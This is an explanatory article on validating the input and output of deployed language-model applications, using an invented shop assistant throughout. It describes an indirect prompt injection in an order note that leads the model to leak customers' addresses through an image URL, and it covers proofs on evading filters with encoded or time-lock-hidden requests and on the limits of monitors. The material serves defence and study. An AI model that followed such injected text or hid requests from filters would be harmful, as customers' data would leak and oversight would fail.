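# Input and output validation failures in deployed language models

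## How a deployed language model application checks what goes in and what comes out

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. Companies build applications on these models, such as support assistants, search tools, and programs that summarise email or write code. The application determines what text goes into the model and what happens to the output, and it can check both. Input validation means checking or constraining what reaches the model, whether a user typed it or the application took it from a document, a web page or another program. Output validation means checking or constraining what the model produces before a person sees it or another program acts on it.

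Input and output checks exist because models have weaknesses that training has reduced but not eliminated. A model may follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's, which security researchers call prompt injection. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in content the model reads, such as a web page, rather than from the user. A user may also word a request so that the model produces content its developers trained it to refuse, which is called a jailbreak. Even without an attacker, a model may produce a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or unsupported. Whether these weaknesses cause harm depends largely on the software around the model. An injected instruction to delete an order has no effect if the application gives the model no way to delete orders, and a false answer misleads nobody if a check blocks it before it is displayed.

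### The parts of an application

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats to LLM systems, defines such a system as a set of components that put a model to use. These components may include a user interface, databases, connections to other programs, and modules that process input and output.

In an invented example, an online shop runs a support assistant that answers questions about orders, deliveries and returns. The shop's developers have written standing instructions, called the system prompt, that set the assistant's tone and duties. The application adds the customer's message and relevant documents that it retrieves, such as the returns policy or the customer's order record. The shop bought the model and then fine-tuned it, meaning that it trained the model further on a smaller set of examples, here several years of chats between customers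 and human staff. The model can call tools, which are ordinary programs that run when the model writes a request in an agreed format. The assistant's main tool sends queries to the order database. The customer's browser displays the reply, turning formatting marks into bold type, links and pictures. The browser and the database are both called downstream components because they receive the model's output and act on it.

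Order records in this shop include a free-text note that the buyer fills in at checkout, such as "leave with the neighbour". The buyer is not always the person who later talks to the assistant. If the recipient of a gift asks where it is, the model reads a note written by someone outside the conversation.

### Validation in ordinary software

Programmers had to deal with hostile text long before language models, and the best-known case is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to most databases. Suppose the shop's website, years before it had an assistant, let customers find their orders by surname, and the program pasted whatever the customer typed between two quotation marks in an SQL command. If the typed text contained a quotation mark, the database would treat the surname as finished and read what followed as more of the command. An attacker could use that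 to read or delete every order in the table. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, traces the flaw to this way of pasting text into commands, which programmers call string concatenation.

The obvious defence, inspecting what the customer types, has limits. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for SQL injection in a public catalogue of software flaws called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), illustrates them with the surname O'Reilly. The name is valid but contains an apostrophe, which SQL treats as a quotation mark. A program that rejects the apostrophe turns away a real customer, one that strips it records the wrong name, and one that lets it through unaltered breaks the SQL command. Lists of forbidden strings are even less effective, and MITRE calls them "riddled with loopholes".

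The remedy that worked is the parameterised query. The developer writes the whole command in advance, with a placeholder for the surname, and the program passes the surname to the database separately. The command's structure is therefore fixed before any outside text arrives. If an attacker types SQL into the box, the database looks for a customer whose surname is that entire string and finds none. This is a deterministic check, meaning that ordinary code enforces a rule and gives the same result every time, without anyone having to judge whether a surname looks suspicious.

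Parameterised queries do not stop an attacker from swapping one legal value for another that belongs to someone else, as OWASP points out. An order number that is off by one digit is still well formed, so the query will fetch a stranger's order. OWASP therefore recommends that developers also give each database account only the access its task requires.

### One stream of text

SQL placeholders keep data separate from the query, but current language models have no equivalent. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the usual arrangement as *p*‖*d*, meaning that the model receives the developer's prompt *p* and outside data *d* joined end to end. The paper adds that nothing prevents an attacker from writing instructions into *d*. SQL queries built by joining strings have the same weakness.

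Developers separate instructions from outside text by putting the outside text between labels or special symbols, and they train models to give the system prompt more weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) built a formal test of how well models keep the two apart. The tester adds an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to either the instructions or the data for a task. A model that separates the two well carries out the probe when it appears in the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the data.

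*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports that none of the models in that test did so reliably and explains part of the reason. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each. In an ordinary model, a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs. The word "refund" therefore starts out as the same numbers in the shop's instructions and in a stranger's order note, and the model has to infer from context which one belongs to a command.

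ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens, so that each token has one representation as an instruction and another as data. The researchers fine-tuned six open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters this way, without showing them any attacks. Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for the same models using labels and special tokens. On average, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

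Developers now build language models without a distinction between instructions and data, but they could build it in. However, more than a quarter of the attacks in one set still worked on models that had the distinction from the first layer. A likely reason is that the model has to take in the meaning of the data to do its job. A surname never has to influence the form of an SQL command, whereas an order note that asks for delivery after six o'clock should change what the assistant tells the customer. Training determines what the model does with that meaning. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible for models that process both kinds of text in one shared representation with no enforced separation.

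### The confused deputy

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a cure. He says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites because parameterised queries keep data separate from instructions. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Detecting such lines, training models to discount them and marking the CV as data all try to impose a distinction that the model does not make.

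One proposed comparison is with an older problem, the confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, gave the problem its name and describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned customers' code into runnable programs, had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one chose the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing records were lost.

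According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer but could not specify which to use for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved this, because there were other sensitive files and there would be more. Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer with no right to the billing file cannot supply one for it.

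David C argues that this fix works for a compiler but not for a language model, which makes the model "inherently confusable". The definition in MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* helps explain why, because it describes a deputy that passes on a request without preserving its original source. In a compiler, a programmer can find the line of code that opens each file and attach the right authority to it. But a model's request to a tool depends on everything in its context, including the system prompt, the customer's message and the order note, so no one can reliably tell which sentence produced it.

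He therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker who gets text in front of the model can make it use any of its tools, and to focus on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. He endorses a rule that came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the remaining risk is intolerable, he thinks the task may be a bad one for a language model.

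David C bases this argument on how models work, not on measurements, and hedges the prediction (there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix). The results for ASIDE suggest that the rate of confusion can fall considerably, but they do not much weaken the advice, because an attacker who can try many times needs only one success. In its latest list of risks, OWASP again ranks prompt injection first and similarly advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

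Hardy's remedy also works for the database tool that the model calls. The shop cannot make its model clearly distinguish whose words it is acting on, but it can give the tool a capability that opens only the signed-in customer's orders. Then, even if the model acts on the wrong person's words, it cannot reach other customers' orders.

### Two entries in MITRE's catalogue

In 2024 MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue, added one entry for model input and another for model output. The input entry, *CWE-1427*, applies when a product builds prompts from external data in a way that causes the model to "fail to distinguish between user-supplied inputs and developer provided system directives". External data includes anything the application fetches from other products or from sites such as Wikipedia. A product has the output weakness, *CWE-1426*, if it uses a generative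 model whose behaviour nobody can directly control and does not validate the results, or validates them insufficiently, against "the intended security, content, or privacy policy".

In its output entry, MITRE says the flaw may get into products when developers rely heavily on input filtering and on model alignment (training a model to behave as intended), "assuming they are more effective than they actually are". MITRE presents this as a typical scenario but gives no figures for how common it is. It also lists a case in which a graphical interface for ChatGPT validated input but not output, so text from the model could run as code in the user's browser.

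The input entry is worded as though the fault lies in how developers construct prompts and better construction would fix it, which fits poorly with the NCSC's argument. MITRE rates cleaning user input to remove misleading or dangerous characters as highly effective. That is fair for input with a narrow form, but it is hard to see how it could hold for an order note in plain English, where no single character is dangerous. MITRE rates prompts that distinguish user text from developer text as only moderately effective, which is closer to the NCSC's view.

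Neither entry describes an entirely new kind of flaw. MITRE discourages analysts from filing real vulnerabilities under the output entry, because the underlying fault is often an older one, such as a program that executes whatever text it receives. MITRE's *CWE-1448*, an April 2026 overview of 17 weaknesses common in AI products, notes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities result from mistakes found in most kinds of software.

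### Five kinds of check

"Validation" covers several quite different operations, and an application can be strong in one while it lacks another altogether.

| Check | What it establishes | In the shop | What usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The text has a permitted shape | An order number is eight digits | Ordinary code |
| Content filter | The text contains no apparent attack and no forbidden material | A scan of messages for injected instructions, and of replies for abuse | Often another model |
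| Encoding | The downstream component will treat the text as text | The browser shows code in a reply as characters and does not run it | Ordinary code |
| Factual support | A trusted source backs the statement | A refund rule in a reply matches the policy page | Often another model, sometimes a lookup |
| Permission | The person concerned has the right to this data or action | A query returns only the signed-in customer's orders | Ordinary code |

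Format checks are easy to run and almost impossible to bypass where they apply. MITRE gives the example of a small program that takes two CWE catalogue numbers and has a chatbot explain the difference between them. The program's author had encoded the output properly but left the input unchecked, so a user could add another request and receive pirate verse along with the explanation. The fix is a rule that accepts only "CWE-" followed by digits. Free text, such as a customer's complaint about a broken kettle, has no fixed format that a rule like this could check.

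To check free text, developers use filters, which are programs outside the model that pass or block an input or output. Vendors also call them guardrails. A filter has to classify text by its meaning, so it misses some attacks and blocks some harmless messages. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other untrusted user and to encode its output for its destination, since a web page and a database need different encoding. OWASP also recommends parameterised queries for database operations that involve model output. These work as well as they do in other software if the shop's developers write the query and the model supplies only an order number. If the model writes the whole query, there is no fixed command with a placeholder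 for its output, so the shop has to rely on permissions.

Checking for factual support is separate from the other output checks because a false sentence can be well formed, polite and correctly encoded, and violate no one's rights. OWASP similarly distinguishes the handling of output passed to other components from overreliance, its term for depending too much on the accuracy of a model's output.

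A permission check depends on what a request would do and for whom, regardless of its wording. Protecting secrets is also a matter of permissions. MITRE describes an assistant whose system prompt contains a secret token, which a user obtains by asking for it. Instructing the model never to reveal the token lowers the risk, but MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, since anything the model receives may appear in its output.

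### A hostile order note and an invented refund rule

Suppose a stranger buys a cheap gift for one of the shop's customers and fills the note box with text instructing the assistant to look up other customers' addresses and include them in the URL of an image in its reply. A format check at checkout can limit the note's length, but this note passes because it is ordinary prose. A content filter may or may not recognise it.

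Some days later the recipient asks where the parcel is. The application retrieves the order record, including the note, and adds it to the prompt. The model follows the note and writes a query for other people's addresses. Whether the query succeeds depends on the database account's permissions. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes a chatbot whose account may read every table and run any kind of statement, so an outsider can gain database access through a plain-language request. If the shop's account has the same permissions, the database returns the addresses, the model puts them into the reply, and the recipient's browser sends them to the stranger's server when it tries to load the picture. A permission check would have stopped the attack at the query, because an account limited to the signed-in customer's orders cannot retrieve anyone else's address.

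The stranger's note could still expose the recipient's own address, because the recipient is allowed to see it. To prevent this, the shop needs the encoding check, which displays the picture's URL as plain text so that the browser doesn't load it. Under the rule David C endorses, the model should not have had access to the recipient's details once it had read the stranger's note. Applied strictly, that rule would stop the assistant from answering many ordinary questions about gifts, so the shop might do better to withhold order notes from the model unless a question requires them.

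The refund example involves no attacker. Suppose the policy page allows returns for thirty days, but the model learned from old chats in which staff often made exceptions and accepted returns after six or seven weeks. A customer asks how long they have to return a pair of headphones, and the assistant says sixty days. A content filter passes both the question and the answer because neither looks harmful. Output encoding doesn't help because the answer contains no code, and permission checks don't apply because no tool ran.

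Only a check for factual support would have caught this error, by comparing the reply with the policy page before the customer saw it. A second model could make the comparison, though it could also make mistakes. Because the return rule is so short, the shop could also use ordinary code to insert the exact policy text whenever a customer asks about returns. If the assistant could issue refunds as well, a limit in the refund tool would stop it from issuing one on day forty-five, but the customer would already have a written promise of sixty days.

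## What mathematics says a filter can and cannot guarantee

The shop's format check on order numbers never makes mistakes, but its content filters and its check for factual support can. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proved theorems about whether better engineering could remove those errors or whether some are permanent. Unlike a test, a theorem covers every filter that fits its definitions, including filters nobody has built yet. But it covers only those filters, so a developer has to compare the definitions with the application before drawing a conclusion.

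### Judging a text by its meaning

The oldest tool for proving such limits is decidability. A set of texts is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given text belongs to it. For example, the set of texts that contain the word "refund" is decidable. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that the set of programs that eventually stop is undecidable. Running a program and waiting doesn't settle the question, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every question about what a program computes, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

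*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to language models. It defines censorship as a function that returns a text unchanged if it is in a permitted set and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. The permitted set may be defined by a syntactic rule, such as a list of banned slurs, or a semantic one, such as a ban on instructions for crimes. A provider may also want to stop a model from writing programs that do certain things, as malware does. By Rice's theorem, the permitted set is then undecidable, so no filter can sort every program correctly.

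Glukhov and his co-authors concede that this result does not strictly apply to real systems, whose inputs, outputs and memory are all finite. They therefore prove a second theorem for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer using any reversible encoding the user describes, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden when encoded if the recipient can decode it.

Suppose the shop's filter permits "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" and forbids another customer's address. A reversible encoding that swaps those two texts and leaves all others unchanged turns the address into the sentence about the parcel. The sentence might therefore be the address in code, and a filter that has no information about the user's encoding must forbid it. The same argument applies to every other permitted text, so the provider has to permit everything or forbid everything.

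This proof depends almost entirely on the assumption about decoding. Under that assumption, a sentence is forbidden if people could have agreed to use it as code for forbidden content, a standard that no human censor could meet either. A shop that only wants to keep readable addresses out of its replies can adopt a weaker rule to which the theorem doesn't apply, but that rule would let coded leaks through. The theorem also applies only to filters that examine just the output. A filter that also receives the user's message may find the encoding instructions there, although Glukhov and colleagues expect undecidability to limit such filters too.

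Their last argument applies to syntactic rules too. A user can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. For example, the functions in a malicious program may each have ordinary uses, so a filter that checks one function at a time cannot determine what the user will build. In principle, a sufficiently capable model could convey any forbidden text one bit at a time using only two permitted replies.

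As the paper acknowledges, this attack works only if the user already knows how the pieces fit together. Someone who collects permitted letters of the alphabet must already know the forbidden text to spell it out, and so learns nothing. Glukhov and his co-authors conclude that censorship is more a computer security problem than a machine learning problem, and they recommend access control. If the shop's model never receives another customer's address, a user cannot extract it by splitting the request into several questions.

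### Filters with less computing power than the model

Decidability concerns what a filter could do with unlimited time. Real filters have to be quick because they add delay and cost to every request. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) examined what an attacker can do when the filter has less computing power than the model. As Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains, the attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not.

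The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. The puzzle's creator multiplies two primes *p* and *q* to get *n* and picks a starting number *r*. The solver squares *r*, keeps the remainder after division by *n*, and does the same to each result, for *t* squarings in total. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes must do the squarings one after another, and extra computers do not help. The creator can get the same answer faster by dividing 2^*t* by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) and raising *r* to the power of the remainder, modulo *n*.

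In a toy example with *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the primes are 7 and 11, so *n* is 77. The solver squares repeatedly modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 at once. With very large primes and *t* in the billions, the creator still finishes almost immediately. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut, but decades of cryptographic practice support the assumption that they have none.

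Given that assumption, take any model *M* and any source of ordinary prompts with enough variety. Ball and colleagues prove that there is a modified model *M*′, and a quick way to generate adversarial prompts, with three properties:

- *M*′ behaves exactly like *M* on almost all ordinary prompts.
- An adversarial prompt makes *M*′ respond as *M* would to a harmful request of the attacker's choice.
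- No filter that runs much faster than *M*′ can distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones, except with a small advantage over guessing.

"Much faster" here means that if the puzzle takes *t* steps, the filter takes fewer than about *t*^ε steps, where ε is some fixed number below 1.

The proof relies on the fact that a language model chooses each token partly by chance, so a string of random digits determines which text it produces. Ball and her co-authors devised a way of sampling text that lets anyone with the same generator recover those digits from the text. The attacker replaces the digits with random-looking ones that encode a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. The resulting prompt reads like any other question about a parcel. *M*′ recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter lacks the time to solve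 the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the attacker's digits from random ones.

In this construction the attacker and the model share no secret, so any user could exploit it. If they share a secret, a variant of the proof shows that every filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual formal meaning of "feasible", can be defeated. This variant requires a weaker cryptographic assumption.

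A separate theorem covers output filters, even those that run longer than the model. For every model, there is a modified model whose outputs are harmful by some measure but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's outputs. Here the modified model puts the puzzle into its answer, and only the outside world has enough time to solve it. The later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), points out that an output filter is trivial to build wherever harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore matters for harm that emerges slowly. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

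*M*′ has a special mode for finding and obeying hidden requests, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that such a model may be contrived. The paper argues that one bad model refutes the general claim even if nobody would build it, because a filter imposed from outside, by someone without access to the model's internals, has to work for whatever model it is attached to. It adds that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later turned out to be expensive, as in 2016, when an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts.

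The reply is sound, but it only establishes that no fast filter works for every model. It does not show that every model has a prompt that defeats its filter, although Quanta Magazine presents the result that way when it concludes that "there's always going to be a way to break through". The result also depends on how much less computation the filter uses than the model. A filter with a tenth of the model's parameters reduces computation by a constant factor, and whether that leaves it with fewer than *t*^ε steps depends on numbers the theorem does not specify. Ball and colleagues go further than the proof when they conclude that developers must use at least as much computing power for safety as for capability.

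The underlying idea has some practical support. Quanta Magazine describes a later paper in which encoded requests got past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots, because the models could decode them and the filters could not. That attack used no time-lock puzzle or specially built model. Only measurement can establish how often filters fail in this way.

### Rewriting a prompt instead of blocking it

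A defence can also rewrite a suspicious prompt and pass the new version to the model. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on such defences without any cryptography. They give every prompt a score for how far the model's response to it departs from intended behaviour, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. A defence turns each prompt into another prompt, and might have these properties:

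- Continuity: similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- Completeness: every prompt is safe after rewriting.

The theorem is that no defence can have all three if safe and unsafe prompts both exist, the score varies continuously, and the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece).

In a simple case, the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and prompts below a threshold of 0.5 are safe. Utility preservation means that the defence leaves 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on unchanged. These numbers approach 0.5, so by continuity the defence must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the defence is not complete. The general proof replaces the line with any connected space in which distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. The prompts that the defence leaves unchanged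 then form a closed set, which includes its own edge. Because the safe prompts form an open set, the defence must also leave unchanged some prompts on the edge of that set, which are not safe.

Bhatt and colleagues also show that the theorem fails if any one of its conditions is missing. If the defence need not be continuous, for example, it can map every number from 0.5 upwards to 0 and leave the rest unchanged. An ordinary filter does much the same when it replaces a suspicious message with a fixed harmless one. The paper's introduction lists input classifiers among the defences it addresses, but its statement of scope exempts blocklists and discrete classifiers. That exemption is correct, and it means the theorem does not apply to most of the filters developers use. The theorem also does not cover training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters or human review.

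The connectedness condition is also awkward, because text is made of separate tokens and no continuous path leads from "refund" to "return". The paper's response is that a continuous function can pass through any finite set of measured scores. The paper also proves a version for finite sets of prompts that does not assume continuity. In that version, a defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe must send two different prompts to the same rewrite. The defence turns an unsafe prompt into a safe one, and it leaves that same safe prompt unchanged when a user types it directly.

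In the shop, a hostile message and an honest one might both reach the model as "Where is my parcel?". A successful defence should do this, and Bhatt and his co-authors do not treat it as a fault. Because rewriting removes the difference between the two messages, the shop must log messages and look for attacks before rewriting them.

Even where the main theorem applies, it guarantees only that some prompt's score equals the threshold. The paper calls the theorem "true but harmless" if responses at the threshold are mild. A stronger theorem shows that a whole region stays unsafe if the score rises steeply enough past the boundary compared with how far the defence can lower it. This was tested on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour with 82 filled cells, 66 of them unsafe. For one smooth defence, the theorem predicted that 3 particular cells would stay unsafe, and all 3 did. On the same map, a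 discontinuous defence that could move each point by up to eight grid steps left no unsafe cells. These tests moved points on a map and did not rewrite actual prompts, but they illustrate how much the guarantees depend on the defence being continuous.

The whole theory, about 360 theorems, was checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The check establishes that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but it cannot show whether the definitions describe a real chatbot.

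### When a perfect output guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, return to decidability and give an exact condition for a perfect output filter. In their model, a policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts. A guard, their term for an output filter, is an algorithm that receives a prompt and an output and either blocks or passes the output. It is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a guard that blocks everything is sound.

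One theorem applies to models that can produce any finite text, given the right prompt and random choices. For such a model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, that algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. Someone who wants to know whether a certain text is forbidden can run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until it produces that text. The search must end, because the model can produce any text. They then give the guard the prompt and the text, and its answer is correct because the guard is exact. This procedure works for any text, so the policy is decidable.

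A guard for an undecidable policy therefore makes infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could list them in a table, correct those verdicts, and obtain an exact guard. A sound guard for such a policy must block infinitely many permitted outputs. These limits still apply when the guard is a language model. Letting the guard make random choices doesn't remove the problem either, since it will be wrong at least half the time on some output.

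Amer and colleagues then sort some policies by type. A ban on particular phrasings is decidable. A policy that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one is undecidable, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, although truth is decidable for arithmetic with addition alone. A policy on what programs do is undecidable, by a version of Rice's theorem that applies to a program's actions instead of its final result.

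Now suppose the shop wants its assistant never to show a card number. The developers write a rule that no reply may contain sixteen digits in a row, with or without spaces or hyphens between them. A short program can enforce this rule exactly by scanning each reply once. But the rule only approximates what the shop wants, because it blocks a sixteen-digit tracking number and allows a card number spelled out in words. Amer, Kinczel and Long stress that enforcing a policy exactly does not show that the policy is the right one.

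<br>

The rule "never mislead a customer" does not give a guard a fixed set of texts to detect until somebody specifies which texts count as misleading. "You can return this until Friday" is true for one order and false for another, and even a true sentence may mislead someone who misunderstands it. The nearest result in the paper is that a policy against messages that lead a recipient to a harmful action is undecidable if the recipient carries out any program it receives, exactly and with unlimited time and memory. No customer is like that, and the paper states that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion", so it does not prove that the shop's rule is undecidable. It does show the value of replacing the rule with narrower ones that a program can check. For example, the shop could require every return period in a reply to be written in a fixed format and to equal the number on the policy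 page.

Real assistants also have a limit on the length of their replies, so the theorem does not apply to them. Only finitely many replies are possible, so for any fixed policy, a list of the forbidden replies is an exact guard. But a developer could not compile this list by checking every reply, because 100 symbols and a limit of 1,000 characters allow more than 10^2000 replies. If the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit. A particular guard may still be easy to build, since the theorem sets no minimum on the work required.

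Amer, Kinczel and Long's result is consistent with the earlier proof by Glukhov and his co-authors that filtering is impossible even for short outputs, because the two results concern different policies. The newer policy forbids a fixed set of texts, while the earlier one also depends on what the recipient can decode.

### Why a monitor of actions can be exact

A guard examines a program's text before the program runs. A monitor, in the same paper, examines each action just before the program performs it, and can stop the program. Checking actions this way avoids some undecidable problems.

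Suppose the shop's assistant is allowed to write small programs that work on the order database, and one of them searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and deletes all orders if it finds one. To judge this program correctly in advance, a guard would have to settle the conjecture. A monitor can instead let the program run and stop it only if its next action is a deletion. This monitor is exact because it prevents every deletion and never interferes with programs that delete nothing. Amer, Kinczel and Long require that someone list the harmful actions beforehand and that the monitor be able to observe and stop every action. A database account without permission to delete orders meets these conditions for deletions if the program has no other way to reach the database.

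A monitor can also take earlier actions into account, as long as the set of forbidden sequences is decidable. For example, a program can enforce the rule "Send nothing outside the company after reading a stranger's order note" without working out what the note means. This rule resembles the NCSC-endorsed one that a model's privileges should drop when it processes someone else's text.

The advantage disappears when the harm lies in the text itself. Showing a reply to a customer is a single action, and if delivering a forbidden text is the violation, the monitor must decide whether the text is forbidden before it allows the delivery, which is the same problem a guard faces. The same is true when a program performs an ordinary action, such as writing a file, but puts something harmful in the file. The shop can therefore block a late refund exactly, because issuing money is an action it can list,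 but to block a false promise of a refund it must judge the text.

### Average errors and determined attackers

A guard that makes infinitely many errors may still make them rarely. Amer, Kinczel and Long show that for every policy, even an undecidable one, every probability distribution over outputs, and every probability above zero, some guard blocks all forbidden outputs and has less than that probability of blocking a permitted one. The guard stores a finite list of the permitted texts among the most probable outputs and blocks everything else. No general algorithm can compile such lists for an undecidable policy, but because they exist, the theorem sets no minimum for a guard's average error. The time-lock theorem sets no minimum either, because it does not establish how often anyone sends an adversarial prompt. The trilemma guarantees that a prompt at the threshold exists but does not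 establish how likely a user is to type it.

Averages over ordinary use can instead understate the risk when somebody is looking for the errors. Amer, Kinczel and Long show that if a fraction α of uses come from an attacker, who gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ each time that happens, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. Suppose one message in 10,000 to the shop comes from an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs at least £50,000. The expected loss is then at least 50 pence per message, or £500,000 over a million messages, even if the filter almost never makes a mistake with honest customers.

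For rules about meaning or effect, the authors therefore advise policymakers to state a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and adversary, instead of demanding that a system never produce some kind of output. The theorems don't provide any of the numbers such a rule needs. A better filter lowers σ, the only one of the three quantities that a filter's verdicts directly control. The shop can reduce λ by limiting which records the assistant can reach and how much money it can refund, and none of the four papers proves any obstacle to that.

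## Laboratory tests of filters for attacks and harmful content

Laboratory tests can measure the error rates that the theorems do not specify, at least for the attacks and harmless messages that researchers include. A useful test reports two rates, because neither means much without the other. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests or replies that the filter blocks.

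### Building a filter and choosing its threshold

Most filters for free text are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort text into categories. The shop's developers might collect several thousand messages, label each one "attack" or "harmless", and train a small language model to reproduce the labels. The trained classifier gives each new message a score between 0 and 1, and ordinary code compares the score with a threshold. The filter blocks a message that scores 0.6 if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

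An input filter runs before the model, so blocking a hostile request saves the computation of answering it. An output filter runs on the model's reply, so it can catch harmful text produced by a request that looked innocent. Chat applications usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, and waiting to filter the complete reply would delay the display. A streaming filter instead scores the reply after every token and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. Users have already seen the text before the cutoff, so the classifier has to predict from an unfinished reply whether the whole reply will be harmful.

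Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured the effect of changing a filter's blocking threshold. They filtered prompts for a small Qwen model using Jev, a model that answers a developer's question with a probability. The test set had 970 prompts, of which 720 were labelled harmful and 250 were harmless but worded to resemble harmful ones. Without a filter, Qwen answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. With Jev blocking every prompt that scored 0.5 or more, the system answered 2.4% of the harmful prompts but refused 10.8% of the harmless ones.

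They then tried selective output review. Jev blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3. Qwen did not refuse 79 of the prompts that scored in between, and Jev also scored its replies to those. This system answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones.

Refusals fell because the blocking threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, and the review step added some back. With the same two thresholds and no review, the system would have answered 6.5% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.6% of the harmless ones. The review blocked 13 replies, and a manual check found that 6 of them were safe. One harmless prompt asked how best to choke an opponent in judo, and both the question and its answer scored at least 0.8. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned both designs to the same limit on harmless refusals, selective review did slightly better than a single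 threshold, but not consistently on prompts they had not used for tuning.

Their figures count every reply that was not a refusal as an answer. In a sample of 40 such replies by the unfiltered model to harmful prompts, 6 were safe, so the share of harmful replies was lower than the share of answers.

### Why most blocked requests may be harmless

Nearly three quarters of those test prompts were harmful, whereas most people who write to a shop's assistant are asking about an order. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are hostile, and the filter catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter stops 950 attacks and misses 50, but it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only about 9% of the 10,940 requests it blocks are attacks.

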